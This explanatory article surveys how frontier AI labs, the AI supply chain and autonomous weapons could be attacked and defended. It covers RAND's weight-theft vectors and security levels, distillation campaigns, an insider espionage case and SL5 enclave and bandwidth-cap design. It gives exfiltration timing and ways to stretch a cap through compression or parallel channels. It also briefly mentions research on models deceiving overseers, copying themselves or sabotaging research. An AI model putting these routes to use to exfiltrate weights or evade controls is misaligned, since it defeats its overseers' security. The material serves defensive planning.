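# Protecting AI laboratories, the AI supply chain and autonomous weapons with AI-driven cyber defence

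## The three targets and why they would need protection

AI-driven cyber defence is the use of AI systems to protect computers and the machines that computers control. These systems look for and repair software flaws, watch networks for intruders, and respond to attacks in progress. Defenders have automated parts of this work for decades, but in the mid-2020s general AI models became good enough at reading code and operating software tools to take on much more of it. People who write about AI security tend to name three places to use them first: the laboratories that build the most capable AI models, the supply chain those laboratories depend on, and the autonomous weapons that governments operate.

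### What the three targets consist of

A frontier laboratory is a company that develops AI models at or near the highest capability available, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Its most valuable property is its model weights, the enormous set of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. The weights contain what the model has learned and are stored as files, so anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model. The laboratory also holds algorithmic secrets, which are unpublished methods and findings that would let a rival build a comparable model. An intruder might also want its training data, source code, customers' conversations, or staff passwords and keys.

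In July 2025 the Federation of American Scientists convened a meeting in Washington of about fifty people from industry, government and universities. *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026), the federation's summary of the meeting, reports that participants thought many AI laboratories still had security "closer to academic or startup environments" than to the kind that protects sensitive national technology. This judgement rests on the participants' experience, as nobody audited the laboratories.

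The AI supply chain is everything that goes into a model and everything the model runs on. The physical part starts with a firm such as Nvidia, which designs a chip. A manufacturer such as TSMC in Taiwan prints the design onto silicon, using machines from a handful of specialised suppliers, and other firms package the chip with memory and mount it on a server board. The board carries firmware, low-level software that starts the hardware before anything else runs. A data-centre operator installs and connects thousands of these servers. The digital part consists of text and images from the web, material from contractors, free software libraries that outsiders maintain, and other companies' models, which a laboratory may use to write or filter training data. The training run uses all of this to produce the weights, which the laboratory copies to the servers that answer customers' requests, often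 in buildings that another company owns. Someone outside the laboratory could alter something at each handover, and there are far too many handovers to check by hand.

Autonomous weapon systems are harder to define. Under the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, a weapon counts as autonomous if, after somebody has switched it on, it can choose its targets and attack them "without further intervention by an operator". The current wording dates from January 2023 and includes weapons that a person supervises and can override, as long as they need no further input to attack (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). The 2012 version used the phrase "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted the removal of "human", but this changes little because the directive defines an operator as a person.

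Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on the human's role. Technical sophistication matters little, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) points out. A ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles in automatic mode can qualify even with very little AI, but a drone that a pilot steers by video does not, however advanced its software.

An autonomous weapon has sensors (cameras, radar, a satellite-navigation receiver), an onboard model that classifies what the sensors pick up, and control software that turns the classification into movement and fire. A communications link connects it to command software, which human operators use to set the area, the kind of target and the time limits, and through which they may or may not be able to call the weapon back. All of these parts are open to interference. The Pentagon's original directive listed enemy cyber attacks and infiltration of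 the industrial supply chain among the possible causes of failure, as quoted in a notice by the Federation of American Scientists.

### The missing international definition

There is no internationally agreed definition of autonomous weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross uses one similar to the American text, covering weapons that can "select and attack targets without human intervention". Kerstin Vignard of the UN's disarmament research institute quotes it in *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a 2017 study of how such weapons and cyber operations interact. Wording varies even within the United States, where a Senate bill uses "identify, select, or engage". Because of the "or", a literal reading would include a system that only identifies targets and leaves the shooting to soldiers.

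The main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on arms that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. In late 2016 they asked a formal expert group to consider a working definition, and they are still working on it. Their review conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November 2026, gave government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Around 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and the convention works by consensus among its 128 parties, as Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* explains. The forum therefore looks unlikely to agree on a definition before late 2028.

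The American definition may change sooner. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline fell in early September, so the department may already have replaced the 2023 wording without publishing the new version.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

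Security engineers divide their work into three aims. Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret, integrity means that nobody alters a system without permission, and availability means that the system keeps working. An attack on any of the three targets can go against any of the aims:

| | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier laboratory | A thief copies the weights | An intruder slips examples into the training data that teach the model a hidden behaviour | A saboteur erases the weights and their backups |
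| AI supply chain | A spy obtains the design of an unreleased chip | A doctored software update reaches every data centre that installs it | A cyber attack halts a chip factory |
| Autonomous weapon | An enemy reads the onboard model and learns what it fails to recognise | False sensor data makes the weapon mistake one object for another | Jamming cuts the link to the operators |

The importance of each aim varies considerably between targets. A laboratory that loses confidentiality still has everything that was stolen, and its model works as before, so the theft may go unnoticed for months. For a weapon, integrity matters most, because firing at the wrong people is far worse than failing to fire. Measures that serve one aim can also undermine another. For example, a laboratory that keeps its weights in a single sealed room makes them harder to steal but easier to sabotage.

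### Who the attackers are

In a paper for the Washington meeting, Hamza Chaudry of the Future of Life Institute relies on a 2024 study by RAND, a research institute with long ties to the US military. RAND sorts attackers into five tiers of sophistication, with a matching scale of security levels for the defence. The lowest tier consists of amateurs with little money, who use simple deception or flaws that are already public. Criminal gangs rank higher. The top tier consists of the intelligence services of leading states, which can write their own hacking tools, recruit a target's employees and tamper with a supplier's products long before delivery. Attackers may want money, military advantage or simply to embarrass a company.

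Insiders are hard to place in a ranking of attackers by capability. An employee with legitimate access needs little hacking skill to copy files to a drive, and may do so out of greed or because someone is threatening a relative. A state that recruits such an employee can get past most of the outer defences.

An AI system may also be the attacker. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), written mostly at Los Alamos National Laboratory, argues that a powerful AI outside human control would be a new class of adversary, with motives unlike those of a person or a state, and that threats might not deter it. Its evidence is research in which models deceived their overseers or showed some potential to copy themselves to other machines. This is stronger evidence that models can show these separate behaviours than that such an adversary could exist. It is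 still a practical concern for a laboratory, because its own models are increasingly insiders, working inside its networks with real permissions.

Unlike the other targets, a weapon in a war certainly has an enemy, who is close by and can pick up the wreckage, whereas a laboratory may or may not have a foreign intelligence service in its network.

### Why single out these three

AI laboratories would need protection because a thief who copies a model's weights has the finished product and can use it as soon as the files are on suitable hardware. A country that steals the plans of a jet engine, by contrast, still needs years to learn how to build one. Chaudry estimates that training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, soon perhaps billions, and that stealing one costs orders of magnitude less. Neither a patch nor a court order can recover the files, and the thief can train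 the model a little further to remove its refusals to help with crime or weapons.

Two things may limit what a thief gains from stealing a model. Running a frontier model at scale takes many advanced chips, which most criminal groups lack and which American export controls keep from some states. Generous and colleagues also observe that openly available models are not far behind those of the leading companies. If so, the thief gains only the stolen model's advantage over the best one anybody can download, and only until the next open release catches up. Participants at the Washington meeting still expected stolen models to give real help to states and smaller groups, especially after adaptation. They may well be right, but that depends on how far the stolen models exceed open ones in dangerous abilities, which changes from month to month.

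The supply chain would need protection because a single flaw in it can affect many systems. Oliver Stephenson, who works on AI policy at the Federation of American Scientists, warns in the same collection that a handful of models now underlie a growing number of applications, so a flaw in one popular model would have "a very wide blast radius". Further upstream, a flaw in a chip design or a piece of firmware can affect the thousands of servers that share it. Vignard similarly argues that a flaw in one weapon's code may be present in every weapon of its class. Greater variety would limit the damage, but the systems would work together less well. An attacker who tampers far upstream, however, has less control over what happens downstream and gives many more people the chance to notice.

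Autonomous weapons matter as targets because an attacker who takes control of one gains physical force without having to build or transport it. Vignard imagines an enemy who turns one against civilians, critical infrastructure or the army that deployed it. People would die and trust would collapse, and commanders might ground the whole class of weapon while investigators worked out whether the cause was a malfunction, a mistake or an attack. This scenario is hypothetical and ambitious, since taking control of a weapon is generally harder than blinding it or making it miss, and most enemies would be content with either of those.

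The number of weapons open to such an attack is set to grow. Drones account for an estimated 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, although this figure includes drones steered by a pilot. On 30 September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. It remains a proposal, with a target date of 1 October 2027, but the US Army wants autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and reconnaissance systems in the field by fiscal year 2028, according to The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the project's leaders set near-term deadlines for the command exactly two months after Hegseth's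 announcement. Engineers can therefore still design security into much of the hardware that would need protection.

### How the targets connect

A single model can pass through all three targets. A laboratory trains it, a cloud company runs it on hardware shared with other customers, and a military buys access. According to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), NSPM-11 is meant to speed up the adoption of AI by the US armed forces and intelligence agencies, and it orders them to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

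The computer on board a small drone cannot run a frontier model, so the link between AI laboratories and weapons will often be less direct, and may run through programmers who use AI to write the weapons' software. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, Pentagon rules in force since 8 September 2026 allow developers of critical mission software to write code with AI. The rules treat such code as unverified input. A human must approve any AI-generated change to functions on which security or safety depends, and each project must keep a record of the models, versions and significant datasets it used. These precautions matter because someone who corrupted a coding model at the laboratory, or on its way from there, could put a flaw in a weapon without going near it. Whether they suffice depends on whether reviewers notice a subtle bug among thousands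 of plausible lines of code.

### The objection from power grids, hospitals and banks

If priority depended on the number of incidents, the hospitals, banks and utilities that people rely on every day would come before these three targets. Criminals attack them constantly, and patients and customers suffer as a result. The Washington participants agreed that, as of mid-2025, attackers still relied mainly on deceptive emails, stolen passwords and known flaws, because these methods work.

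The argument for protecting the three targets rests on the strategic consequences of a successful attack and depends little on how often attacks happen. After an attack, a hospital can restore its records and a utility can repair its lines, at great expense and sometimes after deaths, but no one can make a stolen model secret again. A single successful attack on a laboratory or a widely used chip could shift the balance of power between states, or give a dangerous capability to groups that could never have developed it.

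This answer is more convincing for hospitals and banks than for the grid. A long blackout across a large region would be a strategic event, and data centres need electricity too. The harm to hospitals is also on record, while the worst outcomes of model theft are forecasts, and Stephenson himself cautions that the most extreme forecasts about AI and cyber attacks remain uncertain. Repairing a widely used software library protects both hospitals and laboratories, so they compete for what cannot be copied so easily, chiefly skilled staff, computing power and early access to the best defensive models.

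### What AI-driven defence means in practice

AI-driven cyber defence covers activities with very different stakes. At the cautious end, an AI system reads code that is not yet in use and reports possible flaws to an engineer. A mistake there wastes some of the engineer's time. The system may also write the repair, check that a network's settings are safe, or sort the many alerts that human analysts face each day. At the riskier end, it acts on live systems by disconnecting a computer, cancelling a password, blocking a large file transfer or restoring an earlier version of a program. A false alarm there can stop a training run or take a factory offline.

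Vignard recalls that Edward Snowden, the former US intelligence contractor, alleged that an American programme called MonsterMind might eventually strike back automatically at the source of an attack. Snowden feared that an error could start a war. Finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit it. In 2016 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a contest in which machines had to patch their own software within seconds while searching their opponents' software for weaknesses.

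The operator decides how much of this an AI system may do without asking, and a laboratory, a cloud company and an army are unlikely to make the same choice. Human approval adds safety but takes time, and an attack that runs at machine speed may be over before anyone has read the request. Nobody can approve a response while a weapon is out of radio contact, so unless its own software detects the tampering and responds, the tampering will go unanswered until the weapon returns.

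## How a frontier model or its research secrets can be stolen

A thief can steal a frontier model by copying its weights. Someone without access to the weights may learn the methods used to produce them and train a similar model, or question the finished model until they have enough answers to train an imitation.

### The routes to the weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at the weights, in nine categories. RAND's researchers included a method if they found evidence that it had worked in the real world, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified to uses that remain secret. The great majority have worked against some organisation, though not necessarily an AI laboratory.

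| Category | Vectors | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Using a flaw that the victim has not patched, or a zero-day, which nobody able to fix it knows about |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into revealing a password |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Using a flaw or backdoor in the software that decides who may log in |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a second, less protected copy of the files |
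| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Using flaws in machine-learning software |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Picking up signals that leak from hardware |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Planting a small device, or an armed break-in |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Going through a vendor that has access to the laboratory's information |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee, or sending an agent to apply for a job |

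A real theft would usually combine several of these. An intruder might deceive an employee to get onto a laptop, use the passwords stored there to gain wider permissions, and eventually reach a server that can read the weights. The intruder then has to get the files out. RAND puts the weights of a frontier model in the terabytes, and a single terabyte takes about 22 hours to send over a 100-megabit-per-second connection. The defenders have that long to notice, or longer if the thief sends the data slowly to avoid attention.

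The first four categories are routine computer security, and the experts RAND consulted largely agreed about them. A laboratory can get them wrong through simple oversights. Its engineers need the weights for training, research and answering customers, and may also install them on another organisation's premises. If somebody forgets to delete an extra copy made for an experiment, a thief can steal that copy instead of the well-guarded original. RAND therefore recommends keeping all copies on a small number of monitored systems.

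The AI-specific category includes exploiting flaws in the "machine-learning stack", the specialised software that developers use to train and run models. It also includes using text prompts to make the software around a model run an attacker's commands. Almost all the experts were very uncertain how well these methods work.

The physical methods RAND lists range from a $180 USB cable that gives its owner full remote control of a device to a military takeover of the building. The human methods include extortion, pressure on the company as a whole, and access that the company itself has approved.

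### How RAND estimated the odds

RAND scored how feasible each method would be for each of its five classes of attacker. The scores are expert judgements, not measurements from staged attacks. RAND interviewed 32 people, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six information-security specialists from national-security agencies. It showed experts draft scores, asked for corrections and held workshops where they could debate. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the methods. RAND describes the result as a "conceptual 'center of mass'" of opinion, because some answers were too qualitative to average.

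Each score, from 1 to 5, represents the rough chance that a single operation brings the attacker closer to the weights. In the press release for the study, RAND (2024) gives the example of finding and exploiting a flaw in the machine-learning stack. An amateur might have a less than 20% chance of success, and the most capable state a more than 80% chance. If ten amateurs each made one attempt with an independent 10% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 65% of the time.

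The scores could be too high or too low. RAND assumed an average technology company with ordinary security, so an attack on a well-defended laboratory should be less likely to succeed. But the scores date from 2024, when general AI models were much worse at finding software flaws, and an amateur with a current model may do considerably better. RAND also warns that state operations often go undiscovered for years, which makes any estimate from known cases too low. The scores are least reliable for the states that laboratories have most reason to fear, because the experts disagreed most about the most capable attackers and about methods such as picking up leaked signals.

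### The five security levels

RAND bases each of its security levels on a class of attacker. A system reaches a level if it can probably stop operations by that class and all those below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Who they include |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyists, and more experienced hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Individual professional hackers, and capable groups with other priorities |
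| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Leading criminal hacking groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Leading states in their standard operations | Intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups that can run more than 100 such operations a year |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Teams that tailor their research and tools to one target |

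SL1 and SL2 consist mostly of good general practice, such as installing updates promptly, strong authentication, encryption of the stored weights and outside reviews. They leave out insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks to a laboratory at SL2.

At SL3 the laboratory has to assume that the attacker is already inside or knows the system better than its builders do. It gives fewer people access to the weights and has them work through software that lets them use the model but makes it hard to copy. It also needs two independent layers of security, in case one fails. RAND puts criminal syndicates and insiders at the same level because defending against them costs about the same. The measures only partly overlap, so a laboratory could be well protected against criminals and still fall short of SL3 because its defences against its own staff are too weak.

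The precautions become much more disruptive at SL4 and SL5. RAND presents all its lists as guidance, not a compliance regime, so two competent assessors could place the same laboratory at different levels.

### Why research secrets are harder to guard

A laboratory's unpublished methods may be worth as much as its weights. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extend RAND's earlier work to these secrets, which they call "algorithmic insights". They include better model designs, ways to select training data, techniques for improving a model after its main training, and ways to run it more cheaply. The paper lists 44 attack vectors, identified through a workshop in May 2025 and further consultations with 20 experts.

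Research secrets are hard to protect mainly because some of the most valuable ideas in AI fit into a few sentences. Workshop participants said that the mechanism behind the transformer, the design used by most current language models, could have leaked through a conversation at a party. Limits on outgoing data can slow down a thief with terabytes to move, but they are useless against someone who remembers an idea.

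The secrets are also scattered. The same training method may exist in code, in a design document, on a slide for the company's directors and in the heads of a dozen researchers. Engineers who do not need to copy the weights may still need to understand the method to apply it. Outsiders can sometimes infer a method from a released model's behaviour, which even perfect secrecy inside the laboratory would not prevent.

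Participants in the RAND study rated both the human routes and attacks that exploit weaknesses in the laboratory's own staffing and procedures as highly feasible for all five classes of attacker, including amateurs. They gave amateurs little chance against the machine-learning stack, but an amateur without the skills to break into a server can still approach a researcher socially.

Such secrets are valuable because they save computing power. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research on language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. That is a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, per year. A developer who obtained a year's worth of a rival's progress could train an equally good model with about a third of the computing power, and could use the same methods for the next model.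 Stolen weights provide only one model, which starts to become outdated immediately.

Stolen methods, however, only help someone who can use them. A criminal gang with a training recipe but no chips could do little except sell it, whereas a well-funded rival or a state might gain years of progress. Other researchers may also discover the same idea independently within weeks.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, against the same five classes of attacker. The first two are again mostly good practice. From ISL2 upwards, the central principle is compartmentalisation, meaning that each researcher learns only what the job requires. ISL3 adds a formal system for classifying information, a programme to detect insider threats and a divided network. At ISL5, a laboratory would have to vet staff by government standards and restrict their travel and communication,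 a serious drawback in a field where people make progress by talking to colleagues. These levels add to those for weights, since a copy of the weights can reveal some of the methods that produced them. A company might still reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods.

### The Linwei Ding case

An insider carried out the best-documented theft from a major AI developer. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, began uploading confidential files to a personal account in May 2022 and continued for about a year. According to the 2024 indictment, he copied the material into a note-taking program on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection. The files described the chips and software of the data centres where Google trains its models. While still employed at Google, he was also working with technology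 companies in China, including one he had founded.

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. The maximum penalties are 15 years in prison for each count of espionage and 10 for each count of theft.

Ding's job gave him access, so he did not need a zero-day or a stolen password. He did not take any weights. His case supports the RAND experts' view that insiders are a serious danger, and it is discouraging that this happened at a company with far more security staff than most AI laboratories. The conviction may deter other employees, but it came more than three years after the uploads began, and it cannot undo what anyone has already learned from the designs.

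### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers often use it legitimately, for example to make a small, cheap version of their own large model. A rival can distil a model without permission by opening accounts, asking many questions on the subjects that matter and training its own model on the answers. RAND includes distillation among its 38 attack vectors, along with model extraction, in which the attacker uses a model's outputs to work out its weights.

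The copy has different weights from the original and will be good mainly at what the questions covered. The copier still needs a capable model to start from and the chips to train it. But the method requires no break-in, and any single question may look like one from an ordinary customer. Limits on how much each account can be used, which RAND recommends at SL3, do little against someone with thousands of accounts.

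Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In September, OpenAI described a coordinated campaign against its reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI disrupted the campaign and linked a core cluster of the activity to Moonshot, but offered no hard evidence for the link. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, so there is reason to want evidence beyond their word.

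OpenAI claims that the attackers in its case got round its encryption. If so, a distillation campaign can combine ordinary queries with an attack on the protections around a model. It still doesn't need access to the weights, so attackers could copy much of a model's ability even from a laboratory at SL5, if the laboratory sold the model to the public.

### The public record of stolen weights

Few thefts of model weights are publicly known. In 2024 RAND knew of at least one, and arguably two, permanent leaks of models that were among the best of their day. Meta's language model appeared online in March 2023, after the company gave it to approved researchers. In January 2024 the head of the French developer Mistral confirmed that another model had leaked and blamed an employee of an early-access customer. Neither leak required sophisticated hacking, because people outside the two companies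 already had legitimate copies.

Both cases became known because somebody posted the files publicly. An intelligence service would keep its copy secret, and the laboratory might never find out. Many of RAND's national-security experts said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. The short list of public cases is therefore weak evidence that laboratories are secure, but it is not evidence that a secret theft has happened.

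The distillation campaigns are weak evidence in the other direction. A company that already had a model's weights would hardly need millions of exchanges to imitate it, so if Anthropic's account is correct, the developers it named probably did not have the weights of the models they were querying. A state could still hold such weights without sharing them with its own companies.

### How well the laboratories are protected

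On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. Reuters, in an account carried by Daily Sabah, said it could not verify the report and that neither company immediately responded to its request for comment. The exact rating therefore rests on those two sources and on assessments that outsiders cannot inspect.

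Two former US security officials have made similar criticisms on the record. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied the companies' security, told the Financial Times that the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" (quoted by Gupta in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*). Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who also led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, said that the laboratories "could do a lot more" and that someone should require them to.

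The strongest evidence comes from Anthropic, which has little reason to exaggerate its own weaknesses. According to Gupta, the company acknowledged in its August 2026 risk report that its protections were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against state hackers using advanced methods. It also said it did not believe any other leading developer had reached the necessary level. RAND's SL3 requires protection against insiders, so the admission about them fits Rosen's claim that the companies fall slightly short. However, SL3 refers only to insiders in general, and Anthropic may have meant exceptionally skilled ones.

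Even a laboratory that fully met SL3 would have no assurance of protection against a state, which begins at SL4. Rosen says that going further would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving fewer employees access, which would all slow model development. A company that did this alone would slow down while its competitors carried on as before. She also thinks the laboratories need more help from the government, including classified assessments of the threats they face.

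### Unpublished findings about encryption

Laboratories' secrets increasingly include what their models have discovered. On 2 December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US cyber authorities announced that AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries" affecting the security of some encryption now in use. They said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", as Matishak and Martin report in *Feds* (2026). The NSA separately told the operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand attacks from future quantum computers as well as ordinary ones.

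Most encryption on the internet depends on a mathematical problem that is easy to set but extremely hard to solve without the key. Someone who finds a much faster way to solve it can weaken every system that uses the problem, even if the software has no bugs. Such a discovery is therefore valuable to an intelligence service, especially while nobody else knows about it.

Two days before the NSA's announcement, Anthropic had published one discovery, a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two of the American post-quantum standards, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. Specialists said it fell far short of breaking either standard as used today. Anthropic had shown the work to outside cryptographers and the US government before publishing it. Matishak and Martin say it was unclear whether the agencies were referring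 to this research, and the NSA spoke of several companies. The head of Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, wrote that his company had been "briefed on something" and could not yet give all the details, according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*. So some of the discoveries probably remain unpublished.

Press accounts have made claims that go beyond the official statements quoted in the press. Gupta writes that OpenAI and Anthropic developed software that could break some encryption standards. A Taiwanese summary of the Financial Times article, 聯合新聞網's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭大陸駭客入侵風險高*, says the NSA warned that an adversary who stole the findings, or reached them independently, could in theory decrypt large amounts of sensitive Western data.

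The agency did say that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information in the hope of reading it later. A bank or ministry can replace its encryption, but that won't protect messages a foreign service has already recorded. Replacement will also take time. An executive order of June 2026 sets deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the US government's most important systems and allows until 2035 for the rest. A thief who obtained a practical method of breaking current encryption today could have years to use it on new messages and even longer on old ones.

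Like an algorithmic secret, a mathematical result may fill only a few pages, and one person can carry its central idea out of the building. RAND's two studies do not cover it, because one deals with model weights and the other with secrets that improve AI systems. A laboratory that follows both frameworks would still have to decide how to guard the result. The same applies to a list of unpatched software flaws that a model has found.

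### The objection from open-weight models

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are not far behind the best closed ones, so a thief could get similar capabilities by waiting instead of stealing. Researchers say that China's embrace of open-weight models is closing the gap with the United States, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. If open models trail by six months and a spy copies a closed model one month after its training ends, the spy gets those capabilities five months sooner than by waiting.

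For many attackers this is a good reason not to steal a model. A gang that writes fraudulent emails gains little from a slightly better model, and the weights of a year-old model may be worth almost nothing. But a five-month lead could be very valuable to a state if the stolen model can find flaws that defenders have not yet repaired. An intruder who stays in the network can also copy each new model as it appears, and keep that lead for as long as the access lasts.

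Waiting does not help a thief get things that laboratories never release. Arab News reports that Anthropic used unreleased Claude models for its latest work on encryption. A thief who stole one of those would have a model that customers cannot buy, perhaps without the restrictions on a public version. Research methods and unpublished discoveries may also stay inside a laboratory long after an open model has matched its products.

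The objection also depends on the gap between open and closed models staying small, and copying may be part of the reason it is small. Moonshot publishes the weights of its models. If it trained them partly on the answers of Claude or OpenAI's models, as Anthropic and OpenAI allege, better protection against distillation would widen the gap and make the closed weights more worth stealing. A laboratory with limited money for security should still take the objection seriously and spend most of that money protecting its newest models and anything it does not intend to release.

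## What it would take to secure a laboratory against a state

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes what a laboratory would have to build to keep such models from a leading state. It is a first draft written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with security engineers from the laboratories, government specialists and data-centre operators. SL5 is the highest level on RAND's security scale, and press reports put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The Task Force wants laboratories to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to reach it within six months of choosing to.

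The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those for buildings and chips. It adds to a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and a laboratory would still have to meet most of the usual requirements for high-security government systems.

### The assumed attacker

The draft assumes a top-priority operation by one of the world's most capable states. That means the equivalent of 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of anything public, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. Spread over three years, the full budget comes to about $330,000 per person per year, which is not a lot for experts of this kind. Much of the attacker's strength comes from infrastructure and access that the state has built up over decades.

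A state would be most likely to make such an effort against a laboratory close to automating its own research, the draft's main use case. Thiergart and colleagues expect a model at that stage to be worth more for the research it does inside the company than for what customers pay to use it. A rival state would want to steal such a model or stop it, so the draft covers sabotage as well as theft. The draft notes that OpenAI expects automated researchers by 2028, and the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says automated research will probably arrive before SL5 if nothing changes.

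The authors leave measures against a laboratory's own models for later versions, because most defences against states would also help if a model tried to sabotage research or copy itself outside the laboratory.

### The sealed network and the weight enclaves

The laboratory's research network would be air-gapped, meaning it would not connect to any outside network. It could still cover several sites, including city offices, joined by encrypted links. Traffic on each link would pass through at least two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product would not expose the traffic.

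This network contains smaller sealed areas called weight enclaves. Any system that reads the weights of a protected model, whether to train it, run it or study its inner workings, must be in an enclave, and each enclave must be in a single building. No network link may run directly from one enclave to another. A model in an enclave can design an experiment, but the experiment runs outside, on the wider sealed network, with limited permissions. The strictest rules therefore apply only where the weights are, and researchers can work fairly freely on most things.

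Software in an enclave runs only if the laboratory has tested and signed it. To sign a program, an engineer uses a secret key to compute a short code from the program's exact contents. The machine checks this code before running the program, and changing a single character makes the check fail. The draft also bans interactive coding in enclaves, so a researcher could not type a command and run it immediately. A signature proves who approved a program and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the program is harmless. If an attacker hides a flaw in a program and the testers miss it, the laboratory will sign the program and the machine will run it.

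Because the public cannot reach anything on the sealed network, a laboratory would have to either keep a protected model to itself or sell access to a copy run elsewhere with weaker protection. In a conference talk (*Security*, 2025), Thiergart listed as an unsolved problem whether a laboratory could keep running its models for users at SL5.

### How much a bandwidth limit can do

An enclave has to send something out, or the model inside would be useless. The draft therefore calls for hardware that caps the rate at which data can leave. Unlike software that looks for suspicious transfers, a cap works even if nobody notices the theft. The time a thief needs is simple to work out:

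copying time = size of the weights in bits ÷ permitted rate in bits per second

One terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits. At 1 gigabit (10⁹ bits) per second, copying it takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. At 1 megabit (10⁶ bits) per second, it takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days.

| Permitted rate | 1 terabyte | 10 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 22 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 9 days |
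| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | 93 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 2.5 years |
| 0.1 megabits per second | 2.5 years | 25 years |

In its section on communications protection, the draft leaves the numerical limit to each laboratory, which is to choose one that makes theft infeasible "within acceptable time scales", given the size of its models and its likely attackers. An appendix lists the specific thresholds as an open question.

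A 93-day delay is short when the assumed attacker works for years. To keep a 1-terabyte model safe for two years without relying on detection, the cap would have to be about 127 kilobits per second, just over twice the speed of a dial-up modem. The method suits large models better than small ones, and according to the paper, a laboratory needs other controls if its weights are not much larger than the outputs it has to send.

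These times assume that the thief has the whole channel, and copying takes longer if the stolen data has to share it with legitimate output. The thief could compress the weights by storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16, which would shrink them to a quarter of their size and cut 93 days to 23, usually with some loss of quality. The thief could also use several channels at once. Ten lines at 1 megabit per second each would carry a terabyte out in about nine days, so the cap has to apply to the total that leaves the enclave.

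The calculation does not apply to physical theft, since a thief can take the data out as fast as they can carry a drive. The draft requires staff to use physical media for large transfers between enclaves, but those media are encrypted, so a thief would also need the key.

The cap on outgoing data also limits legitimate work. Language models produce text in tokens, which average roughly four characters. At 1 megabit per second, an enclave could send out about 30,000 tokens a second, the output of some 600 copies of a model each writing 50 tokens a second. A laboratory running tens of thousands of AI researchers would soon reach the limit. Thiergart and colleagues suggest discarding the model's intermediate reasoning and sending only its answers, or sending a plan for an experiment for a less capable model outside to carry out.

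### Buildings and people

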